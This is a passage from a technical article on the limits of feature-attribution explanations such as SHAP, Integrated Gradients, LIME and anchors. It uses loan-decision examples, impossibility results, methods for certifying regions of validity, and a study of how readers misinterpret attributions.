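of the threshold. For the first applicant, t is 4.47. If λ were 0.1, her real score at an income of 52 and a debt of 16 would be between −1 and 1. If it fell a full point short, about $250 more of change in the same direction would make up for it, provided the limit on λ still held. At ten times the distance, the possible error would be a hundred times as large.

Few people who receive an explanation know λ, but the lender can test the implied boundary by running the model just before and just after it. If the decision changes between the two points, there is a real boundary between them. For the applicant who requested 1.55, the lender would approve requests on both sides of the implied boundary at 3.13, so the explanation has misplaced the boundary. Testing only the far side would have missed the error, because the lender would approve a request of 3.2.

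Even a correctly placed crossing may not be the nearest one, and it doesn't show where any edges beyond it are. To find the second edge of the band, the lender has to keep testing larger requests until the model rejects one.

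## What theory allows a reader to infer

Checking an implied boundary means running the model on both sides of it, which few refused applicants can do. Most of them have only the attribution. They can infer from it how the model would respond to a higher income or a larger loan only if every model that could have produced the same attribution would respond in the same way.

### The same attribution from different models

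Suppose a lender uses a model f to score applicants only on the amount they request, x, in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 7. An applicant asks for $60,000 (x = 6) and gets an attribution with a baseline of x = 0. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(6) − f(0), so SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree. The table shows four models the lender might be using.

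| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 6 | Attribution | Slope at 6 | Amounts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x up to 5, then falling by 2 per unit | 0 | 8 | 8 | −2 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| 4x/3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.33 | 5.25 and above |
| 1.6x up to 5, then level | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4.375 and above |
| Distance between x and 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 and above |

Under each of the first three models, the applicant gets her loan, with an attribution of 8. If she asks for 7 instead, her score falls to 6 under the first model and the lender refuses her. Her score rises to 9.33 under the second model and stays at 8 under the third. She therefore can't tell from the attribution whether she would still get the loan if she asked for more.

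In the fourth model, the amount has an attribution of zero because 0 and 6 are equally far from 3, yet every extra $10,000 would raise the applicant's score by 1. Together, the third and fourth models show that a feature can have a large attribution without affecting the score near the applicant, or an attribution of zero while affecting it.

A reader who knows how SHAP works on linear models might divide the attribution by the distance from the baseline. This gives a slope of 8/6, or 1.33, and an implied boundary at 5.25. Both are exactly right for the second model. For the first, the slope has the wrong sign and the implied boundary matches neither of the real boundaries.

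### From four models to a theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear. In one dimension, the construction goes as follows:

1. Choose a neighbourhood of the input, say from 5 to 7, and any behaviour inside it. For example, let the score fall by 2 per unit and pass through 8 at x = 6, so that it is 10 at x = 5.
2. Choose any attribution a.
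3. Set the score at the baseline to 8 − a, and join it to the score at x = 5 with a straight line.

The resulting model has the chosen behaviour and the chosen attribution. With a = 8, it is the first model in the table. With a = 0, the score first rises from 8 to 10, and with a = −100, it first falls from 108 to 10. All three models are identical between 5 and 7. The same steps work for a score that rises or stays level in the neighbourhood, so any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the input.

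Linearity extends the construction to more features. To build a counterexample, one can add up one-feature functions and choose each feature's local behaviour and its attribution separately.

To turn this into a statement about readers, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's conclusion as a hypothesis test. The reader might ask whether raising a feature raises the score, which matters for advice. Or she might ask whether the model responds to the feature at all near this input, as a developer would if they suspected an image classifier of relying on a watermark. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that there is none. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Tossing a biased coin gives a specificity of exactly 1 minus the sensitivity, however biased the coin. The theorem is that, for any rule that uses only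 the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst cases over the models in the class. Suppose the rule answers "the score responds" with probability p whenever the attribution is 8. On the second model in the table, which responds, the rule is right with probability p. On the third, which is level, it is right with probability 1 − p. Since each worst case can be no better than these examples, the two can't add up to more than 1.

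The main assumption is that the model class includes piecewise linear functions, as standard neural networks built from max(0, ·) do. The construction also needs some reference data outside the neighbourhood. If the baseline were inside it, at 5.5 for instance, there would be no room for the straight line, and the attribution would describe a change inside the neighbourhood.

The input gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can be used to answer questions about small enough changes, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail however small the changes are. In the table, the slopes at 6 are the gradients, and each one correctly shows what a slightly larger request would do. But for an applicant who asked for 4.9 under the first model, the gradient would be 2, which doesn't show that the score starts to fall at 5.

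### Correcting for the reference data

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model g(x) = x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. The slope for x₂ is −8, so raising x₂ lowers this person's score. If the x₂ values in the reference data are spread evenly between 2 and 5, their squares average 13, and the SHAP attribution for x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If the values are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the squares average 28, and the attribution is +12. The paper concludes that the attribution can't guide the person's choice, because its sign depends on other people's data.

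A reader who knows the reference data can do better here by dividing each attribution by the distance of x₂ from its average, which is 3.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. This gives −6 and −12, which have the right sign, though neither equals the true slope of −8. The correction works because the model is only mildly curved and never changes direction over these values. It still fails close to the average. At x₂ = 3.55 in the first case, the attribution would be about +0.4, which the correction turns into a slope of about +8 when the real one is −7.1.

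Knowing something about the model helps more. Suppose the lender who scores requested amounts guarantees that the score never changes by more than 2 per $10,000. The score can then rise by at most 10 between 0 and 5, so an attribution of 11 at x = 6 would prove that it rises by at least 1 between 5 and 6. The applicant's attribution of 8 still doesn't prove which direction the score moves, because the first two models both stay within the limit.

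### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make the role of such knowledge precise. (An earlier version had the blunter title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.) They start with the set of models that the reader considers possible. Seeing the applicant's score narrows the set to the models that would give her that score. Seeing the explanation narrows it again, to those that would also give her that explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a set can fit random labels:

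Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The complexity of F is an average over repeated trials. Each trial draws n inputs at random, labels each one +1 or −1 by coin toss, and records the highest average product of score and label that any model in F achieves. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a complexity of 1 means that F can match any labels. A set with a single model has a complexity of 0, since its scores are as likely to disagree with a random label as to agree.

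No explanation of the lender's original linear model can be more informative than the gradient, because the gradient gives the model's weights, and the weights and the score for one input determine the whole function.

The criterion also rejects explanations that meet other standards. A method that gives everyone the same list is perfectly stable, but the list rules out no models. An explanation that only repeats the score is faithful but equally uninformative. An explanation can also rule out a few models and still be uninformative. For a decision tree with three levels, the gradient is zero at almost every input, and seeing this zero excludes only the trees that split exactly there. The remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before, so the gradient isn't informative.

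The results depend on what the reader already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP with marginal values | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
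| If-then rule with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Some input with a different decision | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |

The negative results all have similar proofs. Each proof starts with the model that best fits the random labels and alters it to produce the required explanation without changing its scores at the labelled inputs. This is easy for gradients, because the function only needs to change in a tiny area around the applicant, which almost certainly contains no labelled inputs. Seeing gradients for a few dozen applicants doesn't help a loan officer, because the same alteration is possible around each of them.

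Limiting the slope alone doesn't rescue the gradient. The rate at which the slope changes also has to be limited, by the same kind of constant that controlled the error of an implied boundary. Nor is it enough for a model to look simple from a distance. Suppose the lender's linear model has a tiny ripple:

f(x) = 2x₁ − 4x₂ − 40 + 0.1 sin(100x₁)

The ripple never changes a score by more than 0.1, but the gradient for income now swings between −8 and 12 every $63. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients aren't informative for nearly linear models like this one. The ripple affects SHAP less, since it can change the attribution for income by at most 0.2.

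Changing a model only around one applicant can't control her SHAP values, because SHAP averages scores over much of the input space. But her marginal SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact feature value with her. A sufficiently deep tree can put every labelled input in a compartment small enough to contain no such inputs. It can then fit the labels in those compartments and use the rest of the space to produce the required SHAP values. A shallow tree has too few compartments for this. If it needs all of them to fit the labels, it can't also adjust its average prediction. Anyone who knows an applicant's score and attributions can calculate that average, because the attributions sum to the score minus the average prediction (completeness).

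The argument holds even for sums of one-feature functions, provided that each function is a tree of unlimited depth. Although SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly in such a sum, the result applies only to the applicant's current value. An applicant with an income of 50 learns how much that income contributes compared with the average, but if the function for income can jump anywhere, she learns nothing about how much an income of 51 would contribute.

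The proof assumes that the features are continuous, so that two people almost never share an exact value. This isn't true of many lending tables. Half of the applicants may have the same value for "returning customer", and the proof doesn't apply directly to a model that uses such features. Continuous features can also cause problems if they depend on each other so strongly that real data fill only part of the feature space. In a two-feature example where x₁ always equals x₂, Günther and colleagues show that changing the model's scores for impossible combinations can produce any desired SHAP values without changing any real prediction.

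### How much the criterion settles

One objection is that a local explanation is only supposed to explain one decision, not the rest of the model. SHAP's −40 for debt correctly measures how the applicant's debt affected her score compared with average applicants, even if the model is a very deep tree. Günther and colleagues reply that all of these methods evaluate the model at other inputs to compute an explanation, so the explanation should be informative about those inputs. The objection also doesn't help readers who want to apply an attribution to a similar applicant or a larger loan, because they are asking about the rest of the model.

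A more serious limitation is that an explanation counts as informative under this criterion if it reduces the complexity at all, so the positive results may mean very little. The gradient determines a linear model completely because the slope can't change. When the slope can change very quickly, the gradient still counts as informative but applies only to a tiny area. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say where explanations stop being useful.

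The set of possible models also depends on what the reader knows, so the lender can narrow it by disclosing facts about its model. If the lender truthfully states that its tree has at most four levels, the same SHAP values for the same applicant become informative, at least in this formal sense. Such restrictions don't have to make models inaccurate; image classifiers with low curvature, for instance, can be highly accurate. Günther and colleagues argue that explanations for audits and high-risk uses should come with either a statement that restricts the possible models in this way or a guarantee that the explanation varies slowly within a stated region.

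### Advice that has to jump

An applicant might not care about learning the model and want only recourse, a change she could make to her inputs to get a different decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, ask whether an attribution can always point to such a change and also be stable. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever an applicant at x has some way to succeed,

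φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0 and some y that she can reach and that would get her approved

Reachable means within a distance δ of x. Only the direction of the attribution matters, and any direction that succeeds is acceptable. If no direction succeeds, the applicant can receive any attribution. The standard for stability is also lenient, since the attribution only has to be continuous, so it can change quickly as the input changes but can't jump.

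Even so, some models make the two requirements incompatible. Take the last model in the earlier table, whose score is the distance between the requested amount and 3, and suppose the lender now approves scores of at least 1. It refuses every request between 2 and 4. If applicants can change their request by up to 1.5, then:

- between 2 and 2.5, only asking for less works
- between 2.5 and 3.5, both directions work
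- between 3.5 and 4, only asking for more works

The attribution must be negative at 2.4 and positive at 3.6, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. But zero is never allowed, because every applicant in between has an option. No continuous method can therefore meet these requirements.

| Amount requested | What would work | Gradient | SmoothGrad (noise of 1) | Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero |
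|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | less | −1 | −0.45 | −2.4 |
| 3 | less or more | undefined | 0 | −3 |
| 3.6 | more | 1 | 0.45 | −2.4 |

The gradient always points to the nearer edge but jumps at 3. Advising each applicant to make the nearest successful request produces the same kind of jump. Someone who asks for $29,900 is correctly advised to ask for less, while someone who asks for $30,100 is correctly advised to ask for more.

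SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are continuous here, so each must fail for at least one input. Integrated Gradients is negative for everyone in the band, so applicants above 3.5 who follow it move in a direction where they can't reach approval. SmoothGrad fails only at exactly 3, where it is zero even though moving in either direction would lead to approval. Close to 3, its direction is right but its size is tiny (about 0.08 at 3.1), so a reader could easily conclude that the amount hardly matters.

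Lin and colleagues proved that SHAP attributions computed with a fixed baseline or marginal values can't change abruptly unless the model's output does. The theorem therefore implies that, on this model, these attributions fail to point to recourse for at least one person.

Fokkema and colleagues give a more practical example, a model that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The model scores the squared difference, so either can be the brighter one. For one rejected picture, gradients, LIME and SHAP all produced flat attribution maps, although darkening the background would have been enough for the picture to be accepted.

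### Which models have this conflict

Fokkema and colleagues identify exactly which models prevent a continuous attribution from giving working advice to everyone who has an option, for the case where applicants can change only one feature. If nobody is satisfied without a change, such an attribution exists only if one can assign everyone with an option to "less" or "more", so that the direction works for them and there is a gap between the two groups. In the example, this depends on how far applicants can change their request. If they could change it by only 0.5, those between 2.5 and 3.5 would have no options, and the attribution could pass through zero there without affecting anyone who could succeed. If they could change it by 2, everyone in the band could succeed by asking for less, so the same advice would work for all of them. The conflict arises when they can change it by at least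 1 but less than 2.

With several features, a simpler condition is enough to avoid the conflict. If the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it, then the direction to the nearest approved input is continuous and always leads to recourse. The original linear lender and the earlier lender who approves only requests between 2 and 4 both meet this condition. The conflict does arise when a lender refuses only a middle range of requests.

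When the conflict arises, Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability first, because the explanation is meant to help people get a different decision. They also suggest giving up the single list of scores. A lender could instead tell everyone in the refused band that requests up to $20,000 or from $40,000 would succeed. This advice barely changes between neighbours and gives everyone an option. An explanation could also use a better feature. For the photographer, "increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected picture, whereas the effect of darkening one pixel depends on the rest of the picture.

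Adding a direction to a SHAP attribution doesn't remove the conflict. Albini and colleagues accept that Shapley values don't tell people whether to raise or lower a feature, so they advise the applicant to move it toward the average of their comparison group. This works if the group's members lie on one side of the applicant. But if half of them asked for 1.9 and half for 4.1, their average is 3, which the lender would refuse.

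### Whether trained models resemble the worst case

All three results show that failures exist within a class of models, but not that they are common among the models people actually train. A theorem that holds because of some steeply zigzagging function would matter little to a lender whose model is nearly linear.

However, attributions can also fail on simple functions. One bend was enough to reverse the slope in the first example, and Fokkema and colleagues find their conflict in x². *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and also gives a positive result for attributions that score whole groups. In newer work, *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features, such as income and tax paid, can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once. But the simple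 functions on which attributions fail may be rare in practice, so the reply needs evidence of how often they occur.

A small calculation shows what determines how often the sign is wrong. Suppose a model has one slope from 0 to 5 and another beyond 5, and both slopes come from normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread. The input is again 6 and the baseline is 0.

| Correlation between the two slopes | Attribution and local slope have opposite signs |
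|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 1 (a linear model) | 0% |

The first slope mostly determines the attribution because it covers five sixths of the distance from the baseline to the input. The attribution is informative about the local slope only to the extent that models behave similarly near the input and along the rest of the path. The worst-case theorem allows any relationship between the two slopes, and whether training makes them similar is an empirical question.

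The best evidence comes from tests that Bilodeau and colleagues ran on real data, including a wine-quality dataset and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions, and compared these with how the networks behaved near each input. They tested whether the attributions could show if raising a feature raised or lowered the output, and if the output varied with the feature at all. In both tests, the combinations of sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing would achieve.

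Some of the attribution-based rules were more than 50% accurate, which is consistent with the result. If the output rises with a feature in 80% of cases, a reader who always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time without looking at any attribution. Her sensitivity is 1 and her specificity is 0, so by these measures she does no better than random guessing.

These were ordinary networks, not designed to fool an explanation, so the results are strong evidence against the worst-case objection. We would expect such results if the correlation in the table were close to zero. But they cover only neural networks and two questions, and a lender that uses shallow trees or a nearly linear model could get much better results.

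*AttributionLab* (2023) reports more mixed results from tests on artificial networks in which the correct attribution is known. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, reliably found the relevant features when the test ignored the sign of the scores. It failed when it also had to separate features that counted for a class from those that counted against it. On a real photograph, it gave some pixels positive scores and neighbouring pixels of similar colour on the same object negative ones.

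"Relevant" probably has different meanings in the two studies, which would explain why attributions found the relevant features in one but couldn't show whether a feature mattered near the input in Bilodeau's second test. In the model that levels off at 5, for example, the requested amount matters compared with a baseline of 0, but changing it slightly at 6 has no effect.

The same distinction explains why SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do well in removal tests and still lead to poor advice. Replacing a request of 6 with the baseline of 0 lowers the score by 8 under each of the first three models, as the attribution implies. Removal tests measure how well a method describes large replacements like this one, but an applicant who wants to borrow another $10,000 needs to know the effect of a small increase. Her lender can estimate how often the attribution would mislead people like her by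 running the model on slightly larger requests from a sample of applicants and counting how often the change in score and the attribution have opposite signs.

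## Stating where an explanation holds

From a list of attribution scores alone, a loan applicant can't know whether her explanation also holds for a larger loan or for her neighbour's application. Some methods therefore attach a region of validity, the set of inputs for which an explanation computed at one input still describes the model well enough.

### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the list of scores with an if-then rule. One model in the paper predicts whether loans on the website Lending Club will go bad, through late payment or default. The rule for one of its predictions was that if the borrower's FICO score (a US credit score) is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000, the model predicts a good loan.

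Take a borrower with a score of 670 who asks for $8,000. The rule A is true of her, and two numbers describe how well it carries over to others:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that A is true of z )

coverage(A) = P( A is true of z )

Suppose 200 of 1,000 other loans meet both conditions, and the model predicts a good loan for 194 of them. The rule's precision is then 97% and its coverage is 20%. Dasgupta and colleagues call precision "sufficiency". The rule doesn't apply to a borrower with a score of 720, so she can't conclude anything from it.

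A rule counts as an anchor if, with high confidence, its precision is at least 95%. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. To estimate precision, the software takes rows from real data, overwrites the features in the rule so that they meet its conditions, and runs the model. It draws more samples when two candidates are hard to tell apart. It returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds.

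The table shows how well anchors predicted three models' decisions on new cases, compared with LIME explanations applied to everyone.

| Dataset | Anchor precision | LIME precision | Average coverage of one anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | 96% | 80–81% | 8–11% |
| Reoffending after prison | 93–96% | 66–77% | 1–7% |
| Lending Club | 97–100% | 77–80% | 17–29% |

LIME can match the anchors' precision if the reader uses it only where the surrogate is confident enough. With that restriction, its coverage was higher than the anchors' on Adult and lower on Lending Club. But Ribeiro and colleagues had to tune the confidence threshold on the test data, which a reader couldn't do in practice.

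Anchors work worst near the decision boundary. For one man in the Adult data, the model put the probability of a high income at 57%, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age group and occupation, so it covers almost nobody else. The Alan Turing Institute also notes that anchors require dividing continuous features into bins, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that the search may find no suitable rule if the precision requirement is too strict.

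The exceptions to an anchor may all be people of one kind, such as the building-loan applicants with short projects. The anchor's precision can then be much lower in a population with more of these people, so it needs to be reported together with the population it was measured on.

### The largest box around an input

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, keep the original explanation and ask how far it reaches. They apply the surrogate e, fitted at x, to other inputs u and measure its fidelity:

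fidelity(u) = 1 − |g(u) − e(u)|

where g is the model. They then look for the largest w such that the fidelity is at least θ for every input whose features all lie within w of the explained input's. These inputs form a box with half-width w. Because w is the same for every feature, the features need comparable scales.

In the synthetic test, the model has a slope of 1 near the explained input, which is at zero, and the surrogate has a slope of 0.75. With one feature, the two differ by 0.25|u|, so the correct half-width for θ = 0.75 is 1. With d features, the gaps add up, and the total is largest at the corners of the box, where every feature has moved by the full half-width. The correct half-width is therefore 1/d.

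The search tests one box at a time:

1. If every sampled input in the box passes, the box counts as certified, and the search doubles its half-width.
2. If an input fails, the search uses its position to set an upper limit, then tries a box halfway between the last certified one and that limit.
3. Once there is a limit, a box that passes leads to another one halfway to the limit.

In the one-feature example, a half-width of 1 passes and 2 fails. If the worst input found is at 1.9, the search next tries 1.45. In the experiments, the search stops after ten boxes. Each test samples only the part of its box outside the last certified one, to avoid wasting queries.

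Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways to allocate Q queries within a box. The uniform strategy samples points uniformly at random. The incremental strategy works in rounds, each time picking random centres and sampling a cluster around each. With 1,000 queries, each round uses about 100, so the first round has two clusters of 50 and the second has four of 25. The adaptive strategy also starts with random centres, but it repeatedly drops the half around which the explanation has higher fidelity and samples more around the rest, where the explanation is more likely to fail.

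### The probability of missing a failure

Suppose the worst fidelity in the box is f*, at least ε below the threshold. Let F be the share of the sampled region where the fidelity is within ε of f*. A single uniform query misses that share with probability 1 − F, so the probability of wrongly certifying the box is at most

(1 − F)^Q ≤ exp(−QF)

If F is 1%, the probability that 500 queries miss it is at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%. If F is 0.01%, that bound rises to 95%, and lowering it to 0.7% again takes 50,000 queries.

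With many features, F can be far smaller than that. In the synthetic test with 100 features, the correct half-width is 0.01. In a box twice as wide, the surrogate fails at the corners, but the features' changes mostly cancel out in a random input, so it fails on less than one input in a million billion. A check with 10,000 uniform queries would almost certainly find no failures and wrongly certify the wider box.

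All three strategies nevertheless came close to the correct half-width, even with 10,000 features. This may be because the upper limit is the smallest coordinate of the failing input that lies outside the last certified box. If the first failure occurs in a box with a half-width of 1, the smallest of 100 coordinates is typically about 0.01, which happens to be the correct half-width. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the average or largest coordinate instead, the certified boxes were too wide in high dimensions, as one would expect if the sampling was missing failures.

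The bound also depends on F and f*, which nobody knows in advance. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the sampled fidelities, using either the threshold or the lowest fidelity found in place of f*. But if the samples never reached the failing region, an estimate based on them says little about it. With 10,000 queries, these estimates put the guarantee at 100% for any number of features. An alternative from extreme value theory uses only the gap between the lowest and second-lowest fidelities:

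probability = (1 + gap/ε)^(−d/2)

For the uniform strategy, this gave 99.8% with one feature, 32% with ten and 8% with 100. It is strictly valid only as the number of queries grows without limit, but it at least reflects how hard it is to search many dimensions.

### Trust regions on real data

On credit, heart and image data, the three strategies mostly agreed with a general-purpose optimiser and were much faster. In the synthetic test with 10,000 features, the adaptive strategy took 88 seconds and the optimiser 73 minutes. This agreement is some evidence that the widths are right, though all the methods could miss the same rare failures.

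With SHAP's scores converted into a linear model, LIME's explanations typically held over wider regions than SHAP's. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the explained input but became inaccurate at a shorter distance from it. For one credit applicant, LIME's fidelity was 0.87 at the input and stayed above 0.75 over a wider region than SHAP's. For another, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the input, so only SHAP had a region where its explanation held.

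These regions can be used to avoid computing a new explanation for everyone. On the credit data, about one LIME explanation for every ten people was enough to cover the whole dataset, which saved 80% of the queries. However, a person counted as covered even if just the top 60% of their features fell inside the box. When Dhurandhar and colleagues required 80%, almost nobody was covered by someone else's explanation, because fewer than 7,000 people are spread thinly over 23 features. The formal guarantee doesn't extend to people who are partly outside the box, although their average fidelity stayed above the threshold. Explanations computed for covered people shared 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for people outside.

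Inside a certified box, the surrogate and the model can still make different decisions. With θ = 0.75, the surrogate's probability can be wrong by 25 percentage points, so we can infer the model's decision only where the surrogate predicts at least 75% or less than 25%. The surrogate can also slope in the wrong direction. If the model's slope is 1 and the surrogate's is −1, their outputs differ by 2|u|, and the correct half-width is still 0.125. An applicant who followed that surrogate would move the wrong way even within the box.

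If the lender knows the model's steepest slope L, it can certify a small region without querying the model. For a linear surrogate with weights w that matches the model at x, the error is at most (L + ‖w‖)t at every point within distance t of x. In the one-feature example, the lender can certify a half-width of 0.25/1.75, or 0.14, which is about a seventh of the correct value.

### Attesting a neighbourhood

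For advice about direction, the lender needs to guarantee the gradient rather than the surrogate's output. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius r and a constant δ. For gradients, the lender attests that

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ δ‖u − v‖, for all u and v within r of x

Limiting the model's slope wasn't enough to make a gradient informative in their sense, but they prove that adding this attestation is.

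The attestation makes the error bound for implied boundaries a guarantee. If the lender attests a δ of 0.1 within $5,000 of the first refused applicant's inputs, the applicant can be sure of approval with an income of $52,150 and a debt of $15,700, which is slightly beyond her implied boundary. If the radius were only $2,000, she would learn that no change of that size could get her approved, but not which larger change would.

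An honest attestation also shows when a gradient is nearly useless. For Ana's credit limit, the lender could attest a δ of zero, but only within about $71 of her inputs. For the linear model with a tiny ripple, the lender would have to attest a δ of 1,000, which allows an error of more than one point once the inputs change by more than about $45.

Sampling can't prove an attestation, because the model's output can rise and fall between sampled points. The lender has to derive the constant from the model's structure or train the model to respect it, and an applicant can't do either.

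The nearest input with a different decision is also an explanation that covers a neighbourhood, because every closer input gets the same decision as the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that this explanation is informative even if the model could be any continuous function or a tree of any depth. Practical software usually searches for a nearby input with a different decision, not necessarily the nearest, so it doesn't guarantee that closer inputs get the applicant's decision.

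### Asking the model directly

A person with one specific question may not need an explanation. The applicant who asked for $60,000 couldn't tell from her attribution whether the lender would approve $70,000. Running the model on the larger request answers her question, whatever kind of model it is.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model for the answer. This can also take fewer model runs than SHAP. In their experiments, they ran the model on 20 altered copies of the input to find the true effect of each feature. Their SHAP settings for tabular data used 100 reference rows and 500 sampled feature sets, which can mean up to 50,000 runs for one explanation.

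Questions about many features at once are harder. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an image classifier responds to any combination of changes in p pixels where a watermark might be. Each pixel can change by up to δ, the output can change by at most L times the largest pixel change, and only an output change of at least ε matters. Bilodeau and colleagues test n random combinations and report a response if any of them raises the output. There are no false alarms, and they give the probability of detecting a response as

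1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)^n

With L = 1, a pixel change of 5% and an output change of 1%, the fraction in the inner brackets is 0.4. For one pixel, five queries then give a 92% chance of detection. A 90% chance takes about 22,000 queries for ten pixels and about 210 million for twenty. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially for any querying strategy.

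The formula underestimates the number of queries needed if the response is strongest at the edge of the tested range. If the response peaks where all ten pixels have changed by the full 5%, the fraction falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and a 90% chance of finding it takes about 22 million queries. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per pixel avoids this problem. Every combination is close enough to a tested one that a 1% response must show up, so 3¹⁰, or 59,049, queries are certain to find it.

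All these figures depend on L, the limit on how fast the score can change, because without it the score could spike between any two queries. The limit also lets a single query cover a region. For example, the applicant requesting $60,000 scores one point above the threshold, so if the score can't change by more than 2 points per $10,000, it won't fall below the threshold for any request from $55,000 to $65,000.

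### Rules without exceptions

Logic-based methods look for a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. Some of these methods give each feature in the set a range instead of a fixed value, which produces an anchor with a precision of exactly 100%.

In the lender's linear model, neither of the first applicant's features is enough on its own to guarantee refusal. She would be approved with her debt of 20 if her income were above 60, or with her income of 50 if her debt were below 15. But the lender refuses everyone with an income of at most 60 and a debt of at least 20. It can prove this by checking only the most favourable case, an income of 60 and a debt of 20, which scores exactly zero and is still refused. The rule "an income of at most 50 and a debt of at least 15" is equally valid, so the lender has to choose which range to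 widen. Applicants can use either rule to see which changes are certain to fail, but changes beyond its range may fail too.

Günther and colleagues prove that a rule without exceptions that covers some share of the population is informative even if the model could be a tree of any depth, whereas a rule with exceptions is not.

More complicated models need more checking. For a single tree, the lender can inspect every leaf that overlaps the range. A neural network with 1,000 units of the form max(0, ·) has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, so a solver must rule out most of them in bulk. Dhurandhar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these methods typically handled only tree-based models and quantized neural networks, whose weights take a limited set of values. Related techniques for certifying other explanations required access to the model's internals and were hard to scale.

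### Who can give a guarantee, and who can check it

| Approach | Question it answers | Possible exceptions | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Who else gets this decision? | a limited share of the stated population | many queries |
| Trust region | Where does the surrogate's output stay close to the model's? | failures that sampling missed | many queries |
| Attested gradient | How will the score respond to changes within the radius? | none, if the attestation is true | the model's structure |
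| Direct query | What would happen to this changed application? | anything untested, unless the slope is limited | one query per case |
| Sufficient reason | Which changes can't alter the decision? | none within the rule | the full model |

An affected person usually has none of this access. She may be able to submit a second application, but not 500. The lender could easily answer the most common question by letting applicants enter different amounts and see the decision for each. Only the lender or an auditor with access to the model can provide the other guarantees.

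Applicants can help check a lender's stated rule. If the rule has no exceptions, one applicant who meets it and gets the opposite decision disproves it. An anchor with a precision of 95% takes more evidence to challenge because it allows exceptions. If three out of ten randomly chosen applicants who meet the rule are exceptions, the stated precision is doubtful, since three or more would occur only about 1% of the time if the precision were 95%. Applicants can't run a comparable test on a list of SHAP scores that doesn't state the region where it applies.

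## What people infer from attributions

Few explanations state which inputs they hold for, so readers usually have to judge this themselves. Readers can reach a wrong conclusion because the explanation is wrong, as when LIME gave a score of zero to a feature that the model relied on. They can also infer more than a correct explanation supports, for example that a larger loan request would score higher. Experiments on readers are most useful when they can separate these two errors, because a better attribution method prevents only the first.

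### Correct explanations, wrong conclusions

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested only explanations they knew to be correct. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree to predict disease risk, and took the explanations directly from these models. One was a bar chart of feature importance (how much the model relied on each feature overall). The others were a plot of how the prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual (a small change that would give a different prediction), and the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation.

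Each of the 200 participants saw all four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement concerned information that the explanation contained, such as which feature was most important. The other concerned information that it lacked. For feature importance, this second statement was that raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the bars didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

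| Explanation | Correct about information it contained | Correct about information it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The paper gives only the 39% as a number. Its regression coefficients imply the other figures in the last column.)

Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so participants did worse than chance at noticing what was missing for every explanation except the counterfactual. With feature importance, those who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". Unsure participants picking "cannot infer" as a safe option probably explains little of this difference, because the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often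 than average (1.95 versus 1.88 times in eight questions).

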